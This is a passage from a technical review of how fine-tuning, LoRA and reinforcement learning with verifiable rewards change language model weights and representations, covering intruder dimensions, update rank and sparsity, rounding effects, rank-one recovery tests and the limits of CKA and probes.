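Spreading out an update of fixed size makes intruders less likely, as the theorem implies, but so does aligning the update with existing directions. The last row also confirms that a new outlier in a histogram of singular values needn't correspond to a new direction.

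### Whether the new directions cause forgetting

Fine-tuned models often lose some of the base model's abilities, which researchers call forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured it mainly as the increase in loss on text like the pre-training data. They then changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix that had one:

W′ = W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here u, v and σ are the intruder's output direction, input direction and strength. Setting λ = 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes it. The table gives relative changes from the original fine-tuned model.

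| Model and task | r | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| RoBERTa, question pairs (QQP) | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, sentence inference (MNLI) | 1 | 0.7 | −0.6% | −11.0% |
| RoBERTa, sentence inference (MNLI) | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

Moderately weakening the intruders reduced forgetting and barely affected task performance. Almost removing them could hurt task performance considerably when r was small, so some intruders do contain part of what the model learned. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened directions from the base model with similar singular values. This increased forgetting, so weakening just any strong direction doesn't help.

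The intervention only partly restored the base model's performance. The largest reduction in the RoBERTa and LLaMA2-7B results was 52%. One reason is that the intervention changed only one intruder per matrix and left the rest of the update in place.

The number of intruders also correlated with forgetting. The rank correlation was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and training lengths, and 0.59 across LLaMA2-7B models. This alone is weak evidence that intruders cause forgetting, because a higher learning rate makes the whole update larger and could increase both.

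Size also complicates a result from Xie and Alanwar. They scaled up each of 16 adapters until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 1.5 times the base model's on Wikipedia articles. The scaling factor at which this happened had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median measured threshold for producing intruders. But both are multiples of the trained adapter, so an adapter that is already large needs less scaling to produce intruders and less to harm the model. The two would therefore correlate to some extent even if intruders were harmless. In a second batch of adapters, the damage began anywhere from 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold.

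They therefore scaled up the adapter either only in the matrices where they predicted intruders or only in the others, keeping the total size of the change the same. In Mistral, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the matrices with predicted intruders and to 39 when they scaled the others, a 240-fold difference. The gap was much smaller in Qwen, where perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69, a ratio of about 1.6, and in Llama, where the ratio was about 1.5. Xie and Alanwar regard these ratios as conservative, because matching the sizes pushed some of the other matrices past their thresholds too. But the model may rely more on one group of matrices than the other, which could produce a difference in either direction.

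A strong direction may also do damage without being new. Sawada and Goyal added a penalty that made LoRA spread its update more evenly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 19.6 to 14.6, while the share of singular-value strength in directions without a close match stayed at 96% to 97%. Limiting the strength of the update's top direction gave much of the same improvement, lowering perplexity to 15.7. Wi and Park also attribute LoRA's forgetting to growth in the adapter's singular values. These results fit the threshold theory, since weaker directions are less likely to become intruders, but they can be explained without it.

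Intruders also can't explain forgetting in general. In most of the comparisons by Shuttleworth and colleagues, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA, despite producing almost no intruders. But when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, LoRA models with small r accumulated intruders and forgot the earlier tasks fastest. By contrast, *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly the same forgetting for every r from 1 to 32 when the tasks' gradients are close to perpendicular.

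### What a LoRA spectrum says about fine-tuning

Even apart from the limit on rank, a concentrated LoRA update is poor evidence about full fine-tuning. LoRA's product form, its starting point and the optimizer can all add concentration, and a high learning rate can add intruder dimensions. Agreement between adapters doesn't remove this problem. The GPT-3 adapters shared their strongest direction, but they also had the same product form and started from zero.

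LoRA probably exaggerates a tendency to concentrate that fine-tuning already has. Altaf's full fine-tuning updates were also more concentrated than noise, though far less so than the most extreme adapter that Lion and colleagues describe.

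## Whether reinforcement learning changes fewer directions than supervised fine-tuning

Adapters are poor evidence about unrestricted training, but some of the strongest reports of concentration come from full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Researchers have reported that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves most weights unchanged, but that its updates have almost full rank and avoid the leading directions of the base model's weight matrices. They have also reported that one direction per matrix is enough to reproduce the gain in reasoning. These findings mostly concern different properties of the update, so they conflict less than they appear to.

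### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after their reinforcement learning stage. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, to within 0.00001. In the supervised fine-tuning stages they examined, only 6% to 15% of the weights did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86% of its base model's weights. The paper's definition of reinforcement learning is broad and includes DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers.

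Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights. In the four models whose update rank they report, the updates averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. They conclude that reinforcement learning changes few weights but, unlike LoRA, doesn't confine the update to a low-rank subspace.

Rounding may account for much of this rank, as it may in OLMo 2's reinforcement learning stage. Suppose training produced a rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the update's entries were all the same size, and rounding then erased a random 80% of them. The remaining update would almost certainly have full rank, but its top direction would still hold about 20% of the energy, and no other direction would hold more than about 0.1%. An update can therefore change few entries and have full rank, yet still have one dominant direction.

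Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed in the original run. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, the repeated run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. The two final models shared 90.5% of their weights, but most of these matched because neither run changed them. If the original run left about 80% of the weights unchanged, as their analysis of PRIME suggests, only about half of the trained weights matched. The two runs seem to have reached similar accuracy through partly different changes.

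### What rounding hides

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that the unchanged weights are mostly a surface effect. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value was identical. This test is stricter than a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which misses some real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002, where neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart. By this test, 36.3% to 91.7% of weights were unchanged in RLVR models, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in SFT models. The gap remained in two Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematical performance, where SFT left 18.8% of weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.3%.

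In bf16, a weight has to change by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its size before the stored value changes. Zhu and colleagues' own training runs used a learning rate of 0.000001, and with Adam a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate per update. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00006, which would take about 60 updates in the same direction. If its updates had random signs instead, it would typically drift by only about 0.000036 over the 1,280 updates of a 320-step run, and would appear unchanged.

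When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite concurrent work in which most of it disappeared when researchers stored the weights in 32 bits, although the models performed no better. So we can't conclude that RLVR left the seemingly unchanged weights alone.

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because the training software keeps its running calculations in 32 bits, which lets small changes add up. They also found that different runs changed some of the same weights. They compared pairs of runs from five RLVR models with the same base but different data and algorithms, dividing the number of weights that both runs changed by the number that at least one changed. In one layer, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for weights chosen at random. But the random comparison ignores the size of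 the weights. Small weights register changes more easily in every run, so rounding alone would produce some shared pattern.

### The three gates

To explain where RLVR's changes go, Zhu and colleagues propose a theory with three "gates".

The first gate limits the size of each step. RLVR trains the model on answers it has just written, so one step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. The KL divergence measures this change. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is approximately

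KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each combination of weights. If the KL divergence of a step is at most K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the weights can move, the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ). Some RLVR algorithms penalise KL divergence explicitly. Others, such as DAPO, limit how much a token's probability can change, which has a similar effect.

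The second gate concerns the direction of the step. For the same K, the weights can move ten times as far in a direction with a sensitivity of 1 as in one with a sensitivity of 100. Zhu and colleagues argue that the most sensitive directions of a pretrained model are linked to the leading directions of its weight matrices, and that RLVR's steps therefore go elsewhere. A short step also can't change the singular values much (Weyl's theorem) or turn well-separated leading directions far (Wedin's theorem).

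The third gate is bf16 rounding. It hides small changes in the weights that RLVR moves least, so RLVR appears to leave those weights unchanged when it only moves them less than others.

The second gate is the weakest part of the theory. Weyl's and Wedin's theorems show that any small update preserves the leading directions, whether or not the update avoids them. A limit on KL divergence allows longer steps in insensitive directions, but the gradient determines which way training goes, and it may be largest in the sensitive directions. The limit also applies to only one step at a time, and the KL divergence kept growing in a DAPO run that Zhu and colleagues tracked. The paper's subtitle describes the avoidance of leading directions as provable, but the support for it is experimental.

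### Tests of whether RLVR avoids leading directions

In the published models that Zhu and colleagues examined, RLVR barely changed the singular values or rotated the leading subspaces, while SFT changed both much more. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a controlled comparison using Qwen3-8B. It includes on-policy distillation, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token.

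| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged in bf16 | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Relative change in singular values, order of magnitude | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Share of changed weights that are among the smallest | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

*ISO* (2026) similarly reports that RLVR leaves the singular values almost fixed while the input and output directions change. Small updates generally affect singular vectors more than singular values, so this pattern is mostly evidence that RLVR's updates are small. Scaling up an RLVR update to the size of an SFT update would help show whether its direction also matters, but Zhu and colleagues don't report that test.

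More specifically, they claim that RLVR avoids "principal weights". To find these, they rebuild each base matrix from its leading singular directions and select the largest entries in the result, so principal weights are individual entries rather than singular directions. RLVR changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and the smallest weights more often. Rounding alone could produce both results, because principal weights tend to be large and a larger weight needs a larger change to survive rounding.

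In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhu and colleagues rotated the coordinates of some attention matrices and reordered attention heads in ways that left the model's outputs the same. After RLVR, the weights that changed in those layers overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap in other layers remained high. They conclude that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates.

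However, the rotation multiplies a matrix by an orthogonal one, which preserves its singular values, and reordering the heads only moves weights to other positions. After either change, even an update with exactly the same effect on the model would change different entries. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern of changed entries depends on how the weights are arranged, but it can't show whether RLVR avoids the leading singular directions.

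A masking experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives more direct evidence about behaviour. Before training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they chose which weights to update and froze the rest. They report average scores over four mathematics tests.

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
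| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Smallest | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or smallest | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal weights gave a score about 1.5 points lower than training the same number of non-principal ones. This is some evidence that the principal weights are less useful for RLVR, but the gap is modest, and rounding could explain part of it by hiding small changes to large weights. Without the model's score before training, we also can't tell how much the score improved from training each group.

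The results with adapters are mixed. Under RLVR, PiSSA, which starts from the base matrix's leading directions, did no better than LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) also reports that PiSSA collapsed. But in the same paper, MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions, drifted back towards the leading ones. The paper attributes this to MiLoRA's near-zero starting values and to a gradient that points mostly along the leading directions. If this is right, RLVR has no general tendency to avoid the leading directions, which is hard to reconcile with the second gate.

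*GCPO* (2026), which examines individual training steps, gives the best support for the claim that changes to the leading directions are harmful. Accuracy often fell after brief increases in the updates' overlap with the leading subspaces. Deliberately increasing the overlap also lowered accuracy, and a larger increase lowered it more. The paper also cites findings that the total RLVR update lies mostly outside these subspaces, but that alone doesn't show that RLVR avoids them. If the leading subspaces contain 10% of the directions on each side, a random update would also have 81% of its energy outside both.

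### One direction per matrix

Whatever RLVR's updates avoid in the base matrix, a few of their own directions could still account for most of their effect. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest singular direction of the update to each matrix. They increased its strength until it was as large as the whole update, then added it to the base model:

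W₀ + ασ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where α = ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW, and u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding singular vectors. On average, the resulting models had 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. The paper's abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains, but the figure is a ratio of final accuracies. If a base model solves 60% of problems and the trained model solves 80%, the base model already has 75% of the trained model's accuracy. A model that solves 79% has 98.75% of that accuracy but only 95% of the gain.

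Even so, one direction per matrix worked very well under reinforcement learning, and in one comparison it matched a DAPO-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500. It did much worse with other training methods, including ordinary distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by another model.

| Training method | Average size of the update | Energy in the top direction | Multiplied by | Accuracy relative to the trained model |
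|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 3.7% | 5.2 | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 1.3% | 8.8 | 62.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 1.1% | 9.6 | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 0.6% | 13.0 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 1.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% |

The energies and multipliers follow from the shares of the norm that Cai and colleagues report. For DAPO, the top direction has 19.3% of the norm, so it has 3.7% (0.193²) of the energy.

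They also found that, after an early phase, the top direction changed almost linearly during training. Extrapolating from the first 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B raised the average score on six tests from 46.3% to 53.3%, almost the same as the 53.4% of the fully trained model. But the extrapolation also amplifies the direction, and they used accuracy on MATH-500, one of the six tests, to choose how far to extrapolate.

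*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also reports that one direction per weight matrix closely reproduces RLVR's performance on a mathematics test. However, the paper describes the path of the weights during training as low-rank. Xu's experiments with arithmetic showed that one direction of such a path can have full rank within a matrix, so this may be a different kind of concentration.

### What the rescaling changes

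The multiplier matters for interpreting these results. Cai and colleagues say they match the "L2 norm", which for a matrix can mean either its largest singular value or its Frobenius norm, the square root of its energy. They must mean the Frobenius norm. An update and its top direction have the same largest singular value, so matching that would always give a multiplier of 1.

Scaling a direction to match the update's Frobenius norm strengthens it greatly if it holds little of the update's energy. A direction with 4% of the energy has a strength of √0.04, or one fifth, of the update's norm. Matching the norm means multiplying the direction by 5, which gives it 25 times its original energy and makes it stronger than it was in any model that training produced.

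Suppose an improvement depends on the sum of many small contributions, with 20% coming from the top direction and 80% from the rest of the update. Multiplying the top direction by 5 would produce the whole improvement, so the test would show full recovery. But removing that direction from the trained model would take away only a fifth of the improvement. Recovery after rescaling therefore shows that the direction is sufficient at the higher strength, but it doesn't show that the trained model relied on it.

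Cai and colleagues varied the direction's strength in one experiment. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off and peaked when the direction had about 70% of the full update's norm. Given DAPO's average multiplier of 5.2, that is about 3.6 times the direction's strength after training. When they tested other directions one at a time, the top one worked best, but several other strong ones also improved reasoning substantially, so the useful change is not confined to a single direction.

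The rescaling also makes the comparison with SFT unfair. According to the paper's table, the SFT update was about 1,000 times as large as the DAPO update, although the text gives the difference as one to two orders of magnitude. Putting the whole norm of the update into one direction is therefore a far more drastic change for SFT than for DAPO. The rescaled SFT model had only 2.5% of the trained model's accuracy, so it solved at most 2.5% of MATH-500. Another model trained from the same base, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 62% after only 5% of a reinforcement learning run. The amplified SFT direction seems to have destroyed abilities that the base model already had, so the test can't show whether the direction contained useful learning at its original strength.

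Across the five methods, recovery falls steadily as the size of the update grows. Concentration predicts recovery less well than update size does. For example, ordinary distillation has more energy in its top direction than SFT, DPO or on-policy distillation, but it has the lowest recovery.

Rescaling can't fully explain the SFT result, though. When Cai and colleagues kept the strongest 90% of the directions, which should need hardly any rescaling, the SFT model had only 47% of the trained model's accuracy. Its weakest directions may have mattered, but this loss is much larger than Tang and colleagues found in their truncation tests, and it is unclear why.

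Researchers have to remove a direction to find out whether a trained model relies on it. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test, apparently done without rescaling, on models that control robots. In π0.5, keeping only the top four directions of the update to each matrix in one group of modules preserved nearly all of those modules' performance. Removing those four directions lowered performance below the base model's on five of six benchmarks, so the trained model depended on them.

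The results for another robot model, GR00T, varied by benchmark. On one, the base model scored 62.4 and the updated modules raised this to 81.6. The top four directions of the update alone gave 81.2, while the remaining directions alone gave 65.2. On another benchmark, the base model scored 75.6 and the updated modules raised this to 84.8. The top four directions alone gave 84.0 and the remaining directions alone gave 81.2, so either part of the update alone produced more than half of the gain.

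### Losses outside mathematics

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when they keep only the top direction of the update. They rescale that direction to match the Frobenius norm, because otherwise it "would be too small to come into effect". In their plots, the other directions hold almost all of the update's energy.

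The top direction doesn't stand out much in most matrices either. For Qwen2.5-7B-R1, they list only 20 of the 196 matrices in the model's attention and feed-forward layers as having a second direction at most 70% as strong as the first.

They then compared five trained models with versions that kept only the rescaled top direction. The table gives the change in points on tests of instruction-following (IF-Eval), knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench).

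| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | −7.2 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | −6.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | +3.0 | −2.6 | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | −3.2 | +6.3 | +6.5 | +20.9 |

Scores fell in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions come from the Llama model, whose developer also used SFT before and after reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues suggest that keeping one direction undid some of the forgetting that SFT had caused. They don't explain why Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math became better at following instructions.

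They conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's general abilities. But their test removes the weaker directions and amplifies the strongest one at the same time. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-R1 give a clue about which change matters. Its base model is apparently Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scores 78.7% on IF-Eval, 74.6% on MMLU and 78.3% on SafetyBench. The fully trained model scores about the same on all three, but the version with only the strongest direction scores 74.6%, 71.2% and 73.2%.

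Removing the whole update would restore the base model and its scores, so the top direction that remains must contribute to the losses. Either amplifying it makes it harmful, or it is harmful even at its original strength and the weaker directions normally compensate for it. Adding the top direction without amplifying it would help distinguish these explanations, as would adding only the weaker directions. Ye and colleagues report neither test.

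They also removed the weaker directions during training by replacing the accumulated update with its top direction every 10 steps. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an arithmetic game and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, this lowered the reward during training but had little effect on test accuracy. They infer that the weaker directions mainly help the model earn reward on the training problems. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that the model learned with one direction alone, because all the directions could change again during each 10-step interval.

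Finally, Ye and colleagues compared the top direction with a LoRA adapter of r = 1 trained by reinforcement learning. They report almost no overall similarity between the two updates, although the output directions were closer than the input directions. The overall score is unreliable because their printed formula multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result. Even two identical rank-one updates would typically score close to zero on a matrix with thousands of rows and columns. The comparison of output and input directions doesn't have this problem.

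### How the findings fit together

The update ΔW can have full rank, avoid the leading directions of the base matrix W₀ and still allow recovery from one direction, because these are different properties. Rank counts every direction of ΔW, however weak. Avoidance depends on where ΔW points relative to W₀. Recovery depends on how the model behaves after researchers amplify the top direction of ΔW.

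For example, suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 update has one direction of strength 1 and 999 directions of strength 0.155. The update has full rank, and its strongest direction holds 4% of the energy. That direction can be perpendicular to all the leading directions of the base matrix on both the input and output sides. If a reasoning task depends mainly on the strongest direction, multiplying that direction by 5 and discarding the rest may preserve the gain on the task. The weaker directions may still affect other tasks, since they hold 96% of the energy.

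Cai and colleagues offer a possible reason why the top directions alone can be enough for reasoning. They had a model with only the rescaled top directions write the first 20 tokens of an answer, and the base model write the rest. The base model came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model. Much of the gain may therefore come from starting an answer better, which a simple change to the weights could achieve.

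### Data, learning rate and the size of the update

RLVR's updates are only somewhat more concentrated by energy than SFT's. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, the strongest 1% of directions held about 13% of the energy under DAPO and about 8% under SFT. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning concentrates updates more than the training it uses for comparison, in the middle and later layers of models that reason about images. But DAPO's top direction held 3.7% of the energy, slightly less than the 4.2% that Altaf measured after SFT in a smaller model, although top directions tend to hold a larger share in smaller matrices.

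The source of the training data may matter more than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues report that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, and a version that repeatedly collected new answers left 69.4% unchanged. DPO left only 6.8% to 7.7% unchanged when its data were unlike what the model would have written. Removing the KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%. The intermediate results for on-policy distillation also fit this explanation, since the model writes the answers but a teacher provides the training signal.

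These comparisons involve different models and training runs, so the data may not be the only cause. The learning rate may also contribute. Cai and colleagues used 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning. At the higher rate, a weight of 0.02 changes in bf16 after about six updates in the same direction, compared with about 60 at the lower rate. A fair test would use the same learning rate and update size for both methods, then compare how many directions each needs.

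The order of training also affects the directions. *GRRR* (2026) finds that when developers use SFT and then reinforcement learning, the SFT update is larger and the rotations from the two stages are almost perpendicular. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning mainly reverses the rotations caused by SFT, because a reversal would point in the opposite direction. When SFT and reinforcement learning were applied separately to the same base model, their updates were considerably more alike.

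## Whether a concentrated weight change leaves the model's representations intact

The hypothesis about fine-tuning concerns representations as well as weights. In SMoA's account, for example, the later layers adjust a few influential directions and don't rewrite the whole space of representations. The spectrum of a weight matrix can't show whether that whole space was rewritten, because representations also depend on the inputs and on every earlier layer.

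### A sparse change and a general rewrite

A weight change is spectrally sparse when a few singular directions account for nearly all of ΔW's energy in each matrix that training changes.

A general rewrite is a property of the activations. Suppose a layer of the base model produces the vectors h₁, h₂, … for a set of inputs, and the same layer of the fine-tuned model produces h′₁, h′₂, … for the same inputs. If a single rotation Q, scaling factor c and shift b turn all the old vectors into the new ones, so that

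h′ᵢ ≈ cQhᵢ + b

then the layer still arranges the inputs in the same way relative to one another. In a general rewrite, the vectors change along many directions and no formula of this kind comes close to describing the change.

A concentrated weight change can affect a layer's output on almost every input while mostly just shifting it. For an input x, the rank-one update ΔW = suvᵀ, where u and v have length 1, adds s(v·x)u to the matrix's output. If s is 2 and v·x averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the outputs move along u by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. At this layer, the update adds almost the same vector to every output, so it changes the differences between outputs much less than the outputs themselves.

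But later layers process the shifted vectors. Suppose the original outputs have 100 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each, and vary independently of v·x. A typical vector has length 10 before the shift and about 14 after it. Language models usually rescale vectors to a standard length between steps, so the components outside the shift's direction shrink by about 30%. If a feed-forward unit reads the vector along a random direction, its input is typically one standard deviation higher or lower than before. A unit that switches on when its input is positive would then be active for about 84% or 16% of the vectors, instead of half. Most units change in this way, so one direction in one matrix can alter many directions of the next layer's representation. Intruder dimensions, which tend to accompany forgetting, may be a real example of strong new directions with wide effects.

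The reverse is also possible. If a matrix W₁ feeds directly into W₂, we can replace them with QW₁ and W₂Qᵀ, where Q is a rotation:

W₂Qᵀ · QW₁x = W₂W₁x

If Q turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, the update to W₁ has as many directions as W₁ itself and is 1.4 times as large. Every intermediate vector turns by 90 degrees, but the model's behaviour doesn't change because the second matrix undoes the rotation. This works inside an attention head, where the value and output matrices have no nonlinear step between them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that any invertible matrix can replace the rotation, as long as the next layer's weights contain its inverse.

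### What centred kernel alignment misses

Kornblith and colleagues also introduced the most common measure of similarity between representations, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, put the vectors for N inputs from one model in the rows of a matrix X, and those from the other model in the rows of Y. Subtract each column's mean, and then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of a matrix's energy. Equivalently, each model gives an N by N table of dot products between the centred vectors, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

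CKA ignores constant shifts because it subtracts the means, and it ignores rotations because dot products don't change under rotation. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to ignore rotation because networks that start from different random weights can learn the same arrangement in different coordinates. But a base model and its fine-tuned version share coordinates, and their later layers depend on particular directions. If fine-tuning rotated one layer's output and left the next layer unchanged, the model would probably produce nonsense, yet the CKA between the original and rotated outputs would be exactly 1.

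The table compares CKA with the average cosine between each input's old and new vectors. The first three rows use the 100-dimensional outputs from the example above. In the last row, one direction has variance 100 and the other 99 each have variance 1.

| Change to the layer's output | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs move by about 10 along u | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Only half of the inputs move by about 10 along u | 0.85 | 0.35 |
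| Each pair of coordinates turns by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated values replace the 99 weaker directions | 0.35 | 0.99 |

The second row comes from the same kind of rank-one update as the first, except that v·x averages 5 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, as it might if v responded to questions but not to code. The same weight change could therefore score 0.99 on a test set of questions and 0.35 on one that mixes questions and code.

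The last row shows how little the weaker directions affect CKA. According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), a direction's effect on CKA grows with the square of its variance, so a direction with 100 times the variance of another has 10,000 times the effect. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing only the leading component of some synthetic representations lowered CKA from 1.0 to 0.27.

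The directions neglected by CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, can hold useful information. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a test that deletes the components of BERT's last-layer representation one by one, starting with the weakest. CKA showed a detectable difference only after 97% of the components were deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the representation had dropped from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

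Low CKA scores can also mislead. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, retrained an image classifier to make the CKA between its layers either very high or very low. Its accuracy, originally 85.9%, stayed above 85% in both cases. They also proved that CKA can fall sharply when a subset of the inputs, even a single outlier, is moved far enough.

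Sample size is a further problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the standard formula approaches 1 even for unrelated data when the vectors are long and there are few inputs. Two unrelated sets of N vectors, each made of d independent random numbers, score about d/(N + d). With 1,000 inputs and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the score is about 0.80. Language model activations vary mostly along far fewer than d directions, so the bias is usually much smaller in practice.

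### Probes and exchanged activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model adapts to any shift or rotation of the representations, so it can't detect one. Training the probe on the base model and testing it on the fine-tuned model is a stricter test, because the same direction has to work in both.

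Other tests pass activations from one model to the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a version in which researchers run both models on the same input and insert activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If the base model then behaves like the fine-tuned one, those activations are enough to produce the change in behavior. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another.

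*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) explains that stitching generally uses a trained layer to connect the two parts. That layer could learn to undo a shift or a rotation, so the stitched model might not reveal the change. A direct exchange, by contrast, would fail after the harmless rotation described above, even though the two complete models behave identically.

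Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used probes to compare six open base models, each with 4 to 12 billion weights, to their post-trained versions. For some models, Laubrock also used stitching and exchanged activations to locate the changes. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and they often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 on the d′ scale, where 0 is chance and negative values mean a reversed ranking.

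Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly using any model's representations, even those of several base models that answered badly, and post-training fixed those models' answers.

For two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the developers had released the intermediate versions, and most of the change occurred during SFT. CKA can't rule out a rotation between these versions, so Laubrock also stitched them together without a connecting layer. The stitched models still predicted text well, which a rotation would have prevented.

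For the authorship task, the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, the activations at the tokens after the text, where the question appears, carried the change, and swapping the activations at the text no longer transferred it. In the lower layers, the text's activations also contributed in one of the two models. For negated statements, the text's activations contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, and strongly in one.

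A small amount of fine-tuning data can reverse a model's answers about a text while leaving its representation of that text largely intact. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. The extra examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, while the results of probes at the text changed little. Laubrock didn't measure the spectra of the weight updates, so we don't know whether the updates were concentrated in a few directions.

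Similarity scores alone would probably miss such effects. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports a related result within single models, including GPT-2 Small. An ambiguous word's final-layer activations looked similar in two contexts, yet swapping them largely determined the model's predictions.

### Which layers change during supervised fine-tuning

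In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of representations before and after SFT. They used published base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged each input's activation vectors over all its tokens, using samples of 1,000 inputs from tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills.

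In the 32-billion-weight model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. Zhao and colleagues also measured the mean shift, the distance between the two versions' average vectors. It stayed below 1 for most of the network and jumped to more than 12 in the last five layers.

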